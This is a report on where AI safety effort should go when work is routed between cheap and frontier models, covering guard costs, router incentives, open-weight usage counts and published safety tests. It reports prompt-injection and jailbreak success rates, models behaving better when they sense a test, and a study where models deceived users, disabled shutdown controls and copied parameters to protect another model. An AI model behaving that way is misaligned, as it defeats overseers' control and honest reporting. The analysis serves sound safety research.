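For agents, the cost of screening also depends on how much the guard reads. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average agentic request in October contained 86,200 tokens, most of them earlier instructions, files and results that the agent resends at every step. Screening all of them at $0.02 per million tokens costs about $0.0017 per request. If only 2,000 of the tokens are new and the guard reads only those, screening costs $0.00004. However, a guard that reads only new tokens could miss an instruction that an attacker spreads over several steps.

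Buyers' reactions to a surcharge also matter. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that a measure of price elasticity on the marketplace fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. At 5.5, a 15% surcharge would cut use by more than half, while at 1.2 it would cut it by about 16%. These figures describe the whole marketplace, and a single seller that added a guard would probably lose more because its customers could switch to a rival without one.

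A developer pays for safety training once per model, however many tokens the model later handles. If the training costs $5 million and the model handles 10 trillion tokens, the cost is $0.50 per million tokens, which would make a cheap model uneconomic. Over a quadrillion tokens, it falls to half a cent per million. So the more a cheap model is used, the more safety training its developer can afford.

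Tsoy makes the same distinction. Accidents grow in proportion to tokens, while the cost of safety training doesn't depend on them. A larger market therefore leads to more investment, but the increase is less than proportional. Suppose β is 1, the developer does all the safety training, and its data carries over only partly to customers' tasks (a transfer exponent of 0.5 in the model). Ten times the volume leads to about 4.6 times the investment. The accident rate falls by a little over half, but the number of accidents still rises to about 4.6 times its previous level.

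Open weights complicate this, because the developer pays for the training while other hosts can sell the tokens. Even if the model generates a quadrillion tokens, the developer may not recover $5 million if most of the revenue goes to other hosts. Those hosts could add their own safeguards, but *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) notes that routers such as FrugalGPT and RouteLLM choose a model without considering differences in quality between its hosts. A host that spent more on safety would get no extra traffic from such a router.

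### Router operators

A router operator is well placed to run a guard because it sees all the traffic, but it may earn too little per token to pay for one. *OpenRouter Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* lists a standard fee of 5.5% on purchases of credit. On a million tokens priced at $0.13, the fee brings in about $0.007, roughly a third of the price of the $0.02 guard. At $0.70 per million, it brings in nearly $0.04, and the guard would take about half. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that the shift to cheaper tokens cut the company's revenue per token by about 60% between March and July 2026. The operator could charge separately for screening, but the customers who most need it could decline.

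Some operators route among their own models, as OpenAI does in GPT-5. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models this as a game between a provider and a subscriber. The provider routes between a standard model and a reasoning model, and the subscriber can try again or give up. The subscriber loses time waiting, while the provider pays for each attempt and loses future income if the subscriber gives up.

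Suppose an attempt costs the provider 1 unit on the standard model, which succeeds half the time, and 9 units on the reasoning model, which succeeds 90% of the time. A success then costs an average of 2 units on the standard model and 10 on the reasoning model. If users keep retrying until they succeed, the provider will always choose the standard model, even though users would get their answer sooner on average from the reasoning model if each of its attempts took one and a half times as long. If users give up after one failure, the provider will pay for the reasoning model only when a lost user costs it more than 20 units.

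Mahmood also finds that if losing a user costs the provider less than serving one successfully, the provider can save money by slowing its models down until users give up. In the game, users know how the provider routes their requests, though Mahmood acknowledges that real users usually don't.

This game doesn't account for harm to outsiders. If the standard model writes a working phishing email, the user is satisfied and the provider has saved money, but the person who receives the email isn't a player. Other formal work on routing markets has a similar gap. In *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025), the factors in a user's routing cost include price, transmission delay and congestion. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) designs an auction to achieve a good trade-off between cost and performance. Providers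 report how well they could handle a request and, under the paper's assumptions, do best by reporting truthfully. Providers in such an auction could also report expected harm, but somebody would need a way to check those reports.

Customers can't easily check what a router did. *VeriRouter* (2026) describes a router that sends a medical request to a cheaper, unsuitable model while claiming to have used a specialist one. A customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the router cheated or the specialist model made an ordinary mistake. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that one party can gain from actions the other can't observe. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) finds the same problem in billing, where a provider could report that "Damascus" took four tokens when it took two.

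Some router operators are attackers themselves. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites tests by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine injected malicious code, and 17 accessed cloud credentials that belonged to the researchers. The sample provides little evidence about large commercial routers, but it shows that a router can be the weakest point in a system's security.

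### The companies that deploy the system

When a customer gets a bad answer, the deploying company is the first to hear about it, and it loses the customer. Tsoy assumes that such companies bear all the cost of accidents and finds that competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The developer may invest too little because it bargains with each of its own customers separately and gets only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Those customers would gain by paying together for a safer model, but separate bargaining does not lead them to do so.

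In Tsoy's model, the developer invests more in safety when it sells subscriptions than when it charges by the token, which is how a company that routes through a marketplace usually pays.

All this applies to harms that cost the company money. Tsoy's measure of welfare doesn't directly count harm to consumers, and the main model leaves out people who never dealt with the company, such as the recipients of a phishing email.

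The company also has to be able to tell whether a model is safe. It can find out within a week whether a cheap model resolves tickets, but showing that harmful answers are rare enough can take thousands of test requests, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it added a model. If buyers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, they won't pay extra for the safe one, and its developer can't recover the cost of making it safe. Reputation helps when customers know which model failed, but in a routed system they may not.

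A legal minimum could make up for some of this, but models give conflicting results on the effect of a weak one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests first and specialists that adapt its technology afterwards, and finds that weak regulation can backfire. Tsoy uses a different cost formula, models competition among the deploying companies explicitly, and finds no such effect, although a strict minimum can drive the developer out of the market. Varian's work suggests that when efforts add up, whoever goes first may do little and leave the rest to those who follow. This is a worry in AI because the developer goes first.

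### The volume, severity and system arguments

Few people defend any of the three positions by name. The positions are mostly implicit in what a model includes or where a company puts its safeguards.

The volume argument is that harm grows with use, so safety effort should go to the models that handle the most requests. Tsoy's model, in which accidents are proportional to tokens, comes closest to this argument. The argument works best for frequent, moderate harms such as bad advice, in systems where users don't choose the model. It is stronger if cheap models fail more often or had less safety training, because the next unit of effort then prevents more failures. It isn't useful for harms that the cheap model can't cause.

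The severity argument is that a few failures could outweigh all the others, and that only very capable models could contribute to them. The race models reflect this view by treating a disaster as the main harm from moving too fast, and OpenAI acted on it when it gave GPT-5's reasoning model extra biological and chemical safeguards. The argument's weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which determines the result but which nobody can measure. The argument also ties safety effort to capability, which gets cheaper over time. If next year's cheap model can do what worries people about this year's frontier model, it will need the same safeguards for the same reason.

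The argument for system-level safety is that one guard in front of every model is easier to build and update than safety training for hundreds of models, many of them from developers the company has never dealt with. Uddin and Bauer's guarantee is an example of this approach, but it covers only wrong answers. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* takes a similar approach to privacy, using a program outside the model to check each final request against what the user approved. The legal doctrine of the least-cost avoider offers some support, since it places liability on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. But Varian notes that this is right only in special cases, such as when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. When safety depends on the weakest part, a court would have to set a standard of care for every party, and a careless developer would still be liable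 even if the guard was good.

Shared protection can also make the people who rely on it less careful. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that a system with more backups can be less reliable, because each person counts on the others. Suppose a developer's model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and the developer learns that all its customers use a guard that catches half of those answers. If the developer then cuts its safety training and the rate rises to 5%, users receive harmful answers 2.5% of the time, up from 2% before customers installed the guard.

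## How much work cheap models do, and why buyers choose them

Under the volume argument, safety effort should go where most of the requests go, so the argument depends on how much of the work cheap models do. The published figures mostly measure a close substitute, the share of tokens that goes to open-weight models. For autumn 2026, these figures range from 19% to 78%.

### Four counts of open-weight use

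The highest figure comes from OpenRouter, which counted 3.13 quadrillion tokens in 209 billion requests on its marketplace between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31% of the tokens in the week of December 1, 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending. If open-weight models had 78% of the tokens and about 27% of the spending, their average token cost about a tenth as much as a closed model's.

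These figures come from logs, so they don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only people who chose to use this marketplace. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) presented an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens from the same platform. The full paper, *State of AI* (2026), called the data "a representative cross-section" of how people use language models. OpenRouter now claims less and acknowledges that it isn't the whole market.

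The lowest figure comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, whose *2026* (2026) puts open-weight models at 19% of companies' usage and 4% of their spending. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*, adds that the shares are for US companies and that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers for the report between September 8 and 26. A year earlier, the shares were 11% of usage and 6% of spending. The spending share fell even as usage rose because the average price of open-weight tokens dropped by about two thirds, to $0.13 per million, compared with $0.70 for closed models. At these prices, 19% of tokens would account for 4% of spending, which matches the reported share.

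Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, and marks both with an asterisk in its report. A low figure for open-weight models would benefit Anthropic and a high one would benefit OpenRouter, so it isn't clear which way these investments would bias the 19% figure. Another problem is that decision-makers probably know which supplier bills them the most, but not how many tokens each model processed.

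Databricks, which sells data software to companies, publishes an index based on its Unity Gateway, a service through which customers reach AI models. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the data cover more than 10,000 organizations. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November. These figures cover only models that Databricks hosts itself, not requests that the gateway forwards to outside providers. If most of the forwarded requests go to closed models, 30.9% overstates the open-weight share for the gateway as a whole.

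The web hosting company Vercel also runs a gateway, where open-weight models' share of tokens rose fastest. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that these models handled 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Their share reached 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending in August, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and more than 70% of tokens by October, according to heise online (2026).

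A few heavy users may account for much of this growth. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in June. DeepSeek's models processed 22.6% of all tokens that month, nearly four fifths of the open-weight total.

| Source | Who is counted | Period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
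|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Users of a marketplace | Late November | 78% | Just over a quarter |
| Vaughan-Nichols, from Vercel's data | Applications on a gateway | August | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks | Business customers using models that Databricks hosts | Early November | 30.9% | No comparable figure |
| Menlo Ventures | US companies, by survey | September | 19% | 4% |

### Why the counts differ

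Much of the gap probably comes from who uses each service. A developer who wants to compare 400 models has good reason to pay OpenRouter's 5.5% fee, but a company that wants only Claude has little reason to. OpenRouter's customers are therefore unusually willing to try a cheap model. Databricks' customers mostly came for its data software and got the gateway with it, which may be why their open-weight share is lower.

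Gateway data also leave out the large amounts that companies buy directly from model developers. In late 2025, Aubakirova and Midha put OpenRouter's traffic at more than 1 trillion tokens a day and that of OpenAI's own service for developers at about 8.6 trillion. Suppose that gateways carry a tenth of all tokens, and that open-weight models process 78% of the tokens sent through gateways but only 5% of the rest. Open-weight models would then process about 12% of all tokens. So 78% could be exactly right for OpenRouter and still be several times too high for the whole market. The 5% is invented, and it leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, whose tokens no gateway or provider counts.

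Timing matters too, since nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens for the year arrived in its last eight full weeks, mostly after Menlo's survey had ended. But timing can't explain the gap between OpenRouter and Databricks, whose figures are only three weeks apart. Le Monde Informatique cites an analysis by Tunguz in which the open-weight share on Databricks reached about 33% in September and then settled at around 31%, while OpenAI was cutting its prices.

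Agents are the other large factor. OpenRouter classifies each customer key (the code that identifies an account's requests) using seven behavioural signals, such as the time between requests and how often the model uses a tool. By November, keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending, but only 21% of requests. Agents resend earlier material at every step, and their conversations averaged 112 turns in October, so a file that an agent reads at the start may be counted in the token total a hundred times.

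The token share is therefore a poor guide to the number of requests, which the expected-harm formula multiplies by the failure rate. If every agent on OpenRouter used an open-weight model and everybody else used a closed one, open-weight models would have 79% of the tokens and 21% of the requests. The real split is surely less extreme, but open-weight models' 78% share of tokens doesn't show that they answer most requests. For prompt injection, the best measure would be the amount of new text from outsiders that each model reads, which token counts also overstate because they include re-sent tokens.

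Menlo also reports that agents account for 80% of tokens, but it takes that figure from OpenRouter, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

### Cheap closed models and expensive open ones

Even a perfect count of open-weight use would be a poor estimate of how much work the cheap tier does, because closed models also vary widely in price. Databricks tests coding agents on tasks drawn from its own software. Le Monde Informatique reports that GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded on 89.1% of these tasks, at average costs of $0.05 and $1.62 per task. The price of Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote and published without a human editor.

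| Model | Tasks solved | Average cost per task | Cost relative to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.1% | $0.05 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.1% | $1.62 | 32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96% | $7.47 | 149 |

All three models are closed, so a company that moved all its coding from Fable to Luna would cut its cost per task by more than 99% while its open-weight share stayed at zero.

The table also shows why a company might want both models. Over 100 tasks, Fable costs $742 more than Luna and solves about seven more, or roughly $108 for each extra success. A router that can't predict which tasks Luna will fail should use Fable only when solving a task is worth more than about $108. Meta's Muse Wonder solved 95% of the tasks at $1.53 each, according to Le Fil IA, so using Fable instead of Muse costs nearly $600 more per 100 tasks and solves about one more.

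A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap task either. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a low token price, but Le Fil IA reports that it needed 140 turns per task on average and cost $11.97, more than Fable. These results come from one company's code, so other companies could see a different ranking. Databricks also sells a router, so it gains when customers see large price differences between equally good models.

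Some open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, cost too much to belong in the cheap tier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the price of the best open-weight model at 60% of the closed leader's. The most used open-weight models may also not be the ones buyers spend the most on. DeepSeek accounted for most of the open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway in June, but in Menlo's survey, as 岳 reports it, it got only 15% of US companies' open-weight spending, while Moonshot's Kimi got 61%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sources cover different customers. Chinese models took 89% of open-weight spending in the survey, so the safety effort behind these open-weight tokens comes mostly from Chinese developers.

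Spending data from customers of the payments company Ramp comes closer to a breakdown by tier. Using this data, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that four expensive model families (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending in October 2026, up from 67.7% in September. By this measure, the frontier tier's share rose slightly while open-weight token shares were at or near their highest.

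The two trends are compatible, because a large share of spending can buy a small share of tokens if the price difference is large enough. If the four families cost five times as much per token as everything else, 69.5% of spending buys 31% of the tokens. At ten times the price it buys 19%, and at fifty times it buys 4%. We therefore need to know the price difference to estimate how much of the work the frontier tier does.

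Ramp's figure also mostly reflects a few companies, since 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median company in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company overall spends $16.32. Menlo's figure of 69% looks similar but is the share of companies' AI spending that goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it includes their cheap models and the applications they sell.

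### Routers, defaults and discounts

A company's work can move to cheaper models because someone changes the default model or because a router sends it there. A person changes the default once and can test the new model for safety beforehand. A router may send two steps of the same task to different models, so the company has to test those models in combination.

None of the four counts distinguishes work that a router assigned from work that a developer assigned in advance. A developer can write into the program that summaries go to one model and code goes to another, which spreads the work over several models without a router predicting anything. Either method could therefore explain why Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found an average of more than 30 models in high-volume workloads, and why *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume*, a repost of Vercel's index for May 2026, found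 that most applications with at least a million requests used 11 or more.

Databricks' data on suppliers have the same problem. In July, 64% of the companies on its gateway had used only one provider, and by November 2 that share had fallen to 28%. Databricks counts every provider a company has used since July 20, so one trial request to a second provider permanently moves a company out of the single-provider group. Databricks introduced an automatic router for coding tasks in August, but the index doesn't show how much traffic uses it.

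The clearest evidence that buyers choose models deliberately is their move towards an expensive one. According to Le Fil IA, Opus 5.5's share of the tokens that Databricks' customers used on closed models rose from 7.2% to 38% in the six weeks to early November. A router that relied on Databricks' benchmark would have selected Luna, which solved as many tasks as Opus for about a thirtieth of the cost. People seem to have chosen Opus because it was new and they thought it was better. Fable 5.1's share fell from 5.5% to 0.6% over the same period, although it had the highest score on the benchmark.

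Vercel's figures for individual teams also suggest that buyers are making many separate decisions. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reported that the average price per token on the gateway fell by 13.6% in July, but the median team's price fell by only 2.9%. A quarter of teams cut their price by more than 30%, and another quarter paid at least 20% more than in June. If routers were steadily moving everyone's work to cheaper models, most teams' prices should have moved in the same direction. Some of the variation is probably noise, because the teams that had been paying most tended to pay less the next month and those that had been paying least tended to pay more.

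Some of the fall in prices that looks like a shift to cheap models comes from discounts on stored input. On OpenRouter, an input token that the provider has already stored costs about an eighth as much as a new one. If an agent gets 90% of its input at that discount, its average input price falls by 79% on the same model. This helps explain why the average price for agents fell from $1.00 per million tokens in January to $0.12 in November, while the price for human users only halved, from $0.82 to $0.41.

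Most of the recent movement of work between models seems to come from people picking new models, judging by the evidence from Databricks and Vercel. Automatic routers, such as Uber's, also move some work. Providers can also choose for the user, as OpenAI did when it made its fastest model the default for free users.

### Which tasks get the expensive models

Token counts and spending don't measure the consequences of a model's mistakes. A better measure would be each tier's share of the tasks where a mistake does serious damage, but only a few figures approximate it.

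Vercel compared prices across types of application in *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* and concluded that the cost of a use case reflects how expensive a wrong answer is rather than how many tokens the work takes. Spending per token was far higher for back-office and recruiting applications than for personal assistants and coding agents, and about 60% higher for business applications than for consumer ones. According to Vercel, Anthropic's models accounted for at least 72% of spending in every high-stakes use case in June.

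This supports the idea that buyers save the better models for high-stakes work, which weakens the volume argument. If cheap models mostly do low-stakes work, their failures do less harm on average. But 72% of the spending can buy a small share of the work. If Anthropic's tokens cost ten times as much as the others, it buys about 20% of the tokens, and cheaper models process the other 80%, even in high-stakes applications. Anthropic also sells cheap models, so its share isn't the same as the frontier tier's.

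Buyers also judge stakes by what they could lose. If a recruiting model rejects a good applicant, the applicant suffers much of the harm, and no one pays more per token to protect them.

Price can also mislead with coding agents, which are cheap per token, partly because they reread so much stored text, but can delete a customer database. On Vercel's gateway in May, just under a quarter of requests ended in a tool call, in which the model asks a program to take an action such as running a command or changing a file. Those requests accounted for well over half of all tokens. On OpenRouter, 80% of agents' requests used a tool, compared with 1% of human users' requests, and agents' requests cost less than a third as much per token.

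Ramp's figures by department correspond to kinds of work. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending he could classify in October, while customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. He expects support work to rely on cheaper and faster models. If he is right, cheap models will handle more and more conversations with the public, including some about medicines or debts. Each conversation is less likely to end in disaster than a coding agent's work, but there will be many of them, and the customers won't have chosen the model.

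### What buyers weigh when they switch

Companies used to rarely change AI providers. In mid-2025, 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing, according to BigDATAwire's account of an earlier Menlo report. Open-weight models' share of companies' workloads had fallen from 19% to 13% in six months. Their rise to 19% of usage in Menlo's 2026 survey may therefore be partly a recovery, if the two surveys measured the same thing.

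*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reports a survey of technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. More than a third of the companies preferred closed models. According to The Decoder, the chiefs' reasons were that closed models were improving faster, that their own companies lacked AI specialists, and that they worried about data security. They had also come to trust developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic more over the previous two years.

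Data security overlaps with safety, since prompt injection is one way to steal data. But a company can worry about its data without ever testing whether a model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. The same worry can also push buyers toward open-weight models, which a company can run on its own computers without sending any data out. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in July that customers of leading models give up proprietary data as well as money. He was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time.

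By the summer, cost was the main pressure on buyers. O'Brien describes companies that had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible and then saw costs rise without a similar rise in productivity. Vincent Gusdorf, head of AI analytics at the ratings agency Moody's, told him that people realized how expensive the tools were once the bills came in. Buyers can easily compare prices across models, and they see the effect on their bill within a month.

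The American telecoms company AT&T moved some of its AI work to cheaper models to save money. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reported that the company cut the cost of coding and some other AI tasks by up to 56% with tools that send employees' requests to cheaper models, though the average saving was probably smaller. Holmes's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* cites AT&T's Mark Austin on a plan to use open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron for more of the work, so that the staff's bill for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models doesn't grow over the next few years.

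AT&T will keep using frontier models under this plan, but for a smaller share of its work. Suppose frontier models process 40% of its tokens today. If total use triples while spending on frontier models and their prices stay flat, their share falls to about 13%. This would happen even if AT&T moved no existing tasks to cheaper models, because the cheaper models would handle all the new work. If frontier prices fall, the same budget buys more tokens and the drop is smaller.

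Databricks evaluates new models within days of their release, according to Le Fil IA, and decided against moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 because the improvement didn't justify the extra cost. It later made Opus 5.5 the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after finding that a session cost 29% less than with its predecessor. The public index ranks models by success rate, time per task and cost per task, but not by how often they delete something they shouldn't or follow a planted instruction.

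It is hard to tell whether any of these companies tested safety before switching. AT&T's saving and Uber's flat spending show that the cheaper models were useful enough to keep, but both could have happened with or without careful testing. Large companies usually review the security of new suppliers and have little reason to publish the results, so the lack of published tests isn't good evidence that they skipped them. But it does let other buyers make the same switch to save money without learning what AT&T or Uber checked first.

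Buyers also have little time to test models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported Vercel's finding that models on its gateway have a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic on models less than two months old. OpenRouter added about 1.8 models a day in 2026. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers are harmful would take about 2,300 test requests. The tokens would cost very little, but a reviewer who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Another model could grade the answers in an afternoon, but the company would then need to know how often the grader misses a harmful one.

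## Safety tests of cheap and frontier models

A company that can't spend five weeks testing each new model has to rely on published tests, which come mostly from developers, government institutes and research groups. The tests most relevant to routing measure three kinds of failure: harmful compliance, prompt injection and misaligned action. Harmful compliance means helping with a request the model should refuse, and misaligned action is harm the model does on its own initiative, such as deceiving its user or disabling a control.

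The claim that cheap models are less safe could mean that small models are less safe than large ones from the same developer, that open-weight models are less safe than closed ones, or that a compressed or retrained copy is less safe than the original. A company can save money by using the first kind of model in each comparison, and the evidence on each comparison is different.

### Small and large models from one developer

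Small models are not always less safe than larger ones. In Anthropic's October 2025 tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger and more expensive model. Anthropic called the result its strongest so far. Sonnet 4.5 also served as the auditor in these tests. It invented scenarios, played the user, supplied fake tool results and sometimes rewound a conversation to try something else. It also graded 830 transcripts for 18 kinds of behaviour.

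Haiku's lead over Sonnet is uncertain because, in 9% of transcripts, Haiku's output mentioned that it might be in a test. That was more than three times the rate for Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's largest model. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it does in ordinary use, and this problem largely invalidated three other scenarios that Anthropic had built by hand. Anthropic thought Haiku was probably slightly better than Sonnet but wasn't confident about such a small difference. It's safer to conclude that Haiku was about as good.

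The two models also did about equally well on harmful requests made in a single message. Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.4% of them, Sonnet 4.5 to 99.3% and Opus 4.1 to 98.8%. The older Haiku 3.5 scored highest, at 99.7%, but it also refused 4.3% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.02% for Haiku 4.5. A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing too much, so the two rates need to be read together.

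Safeguards around the model can change how models rank on safety. On 49 malicious requests to a coding agent, Haiku 4.5 refused 69%, Sonnet 4.5 67% and Haiku 3.5 70%. With revised safety instructions from Anthropic, they refused 99%, 96% and 80% respectively. In prompt injection tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, Haiku 4.5 resisted 72% of attacks and Sonnet 78%. When a guard model for such attacks was added, Haiku resisted 92% and Sonnet 83%.

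Only part of the Haiku 4.5 result holds for later generations. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than its predecessor on most measures but less aligned than recent models in the more capable Opus and Mythos classes. In October Anthropic (2026) published results for Haiku 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its safety tests. The figures below are for the models without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

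| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Prompt injections that succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 nearly tied, with Haiku refusing slightly more harmful requests. The coding test had 61 harmful requests, each run ten times, so the gap of 3.3 percentage points amounts to two requests. Opus may also be more permissive by design. Anthropic reported that, of the models it compared, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. Mythos 5.1, an even more capable model, refused more than either, declining 88.5% of the coding requests and 87.5% of the computer tasks.

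The large 2026 models don't consistently do better on other tests either. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of long conversations in which another model tried to get help with election misinformation and similar abuses, the best result of any recent model Anthropic tested. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Opus 5.5 on a test of whether a model will say something it believes is false under pressure. But Opus misled users less often than Sonnet on most of the eight behaviours Anthropic measured in about 4,100 simulated sessions.

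The larger models are clearly better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. On a benchmark that Gray Swan made with the British and American government institutes, attackers succeeded about seven times as often against Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5. Haiku was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when it used other tools and 0.2% when it wrote code. A company that uses Haiku only to read code therefore faces much less risk.

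Haiku 5.5 does far better than Haiku 4.5 on safety tests, even though it costs about 75% less to run on average, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 scenarios. On coding tasks, it succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 and in fewer than 1 in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because an attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 would probably succeed more often.

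These scores also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Haiku 4.5 had some of the best results among 25 model variants on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A year later, on the newer benchmark, new attacks succeeded against the same model 83% of the time within 15 attempts. A company that chose Haiku 4.5 for its good prompt-injection scores and never tested it again would now have a very vulnerable agent.

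These results can replace the invented failure rates in the expected-harm calculation. Suppose a system sends the cheap model four times as many requests as the frontier model, and safety effort cuts either model's failure rate by the same proportion. On harmful coding requests, Haiku 5.5 fails 15.7% of the time and Opus 5.5 fails 19.0%, so the effort does more good on Opus if Opus's failures are more than 3.3 times as severe as Haiku's. On prompt injection, they would have to be more than 28 times as severe. The calculation assumes that the ratio between the two failure rates is the same in real use as in the tests, although both models should fail far less often on ordinary requests.

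Where to focus safety effort therefore depends on the type of failure, even among one developer's models. Haiku 5.5 needs more work than Opus on prompt injection, but no more on refusals. The pattern could differ for OpenAI's and Google's small models, since those companies train and test their models differently.

A model with a good audit score may still fail to follow instructions. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other model, including Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers reported deception, disabled shutdown controls and copying of model parameters. A company can't avoid this problem by choosing only cheap or only frontier models.

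Small models might also be worse at checking other models' work. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told Claude wrote it. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. A cascade that uses Haiku 4.5 to check another Claude model's answers could therefore accept too many of them. But Haiku was also the oldest of these models, so its age rather than its size could explain the result.

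### Open-weight and closed models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has evaluated several leading Chinese open-weight models. Its results for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, are mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers put the model in a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. They used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, but none hijacked GLM-5.2.

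CAISI then used an automated system that continually generates new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task, hidden in one kind of material, so it is weaker evidence of how GLM-5.2 would do against other attacks.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how harmful a request looked. It refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a known flaw in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. These tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and a security researcher might legitimately make the same request. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though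 less often than the other Chinese models.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that attackers with little skill could bypass the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Its methods differed from CAISI's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between this result and GLM-5.2's refusals suggests that a company shouldn't judge a model's safety just by whether its weights are open.

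Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, didn't refuse offensive cyber work either. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8 and on a simulated attack on a company's network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks or the attack.

The government results are a better comparison of products than of models. In its refusal and hijacking tests, CAISI tested American developers' closed models as ordinary customers get them, with the developers' guard models in place. It ran the open-weight models on its own servers with nothing added, so a company that adds its own guard could get quite different results from the same open-weight model.

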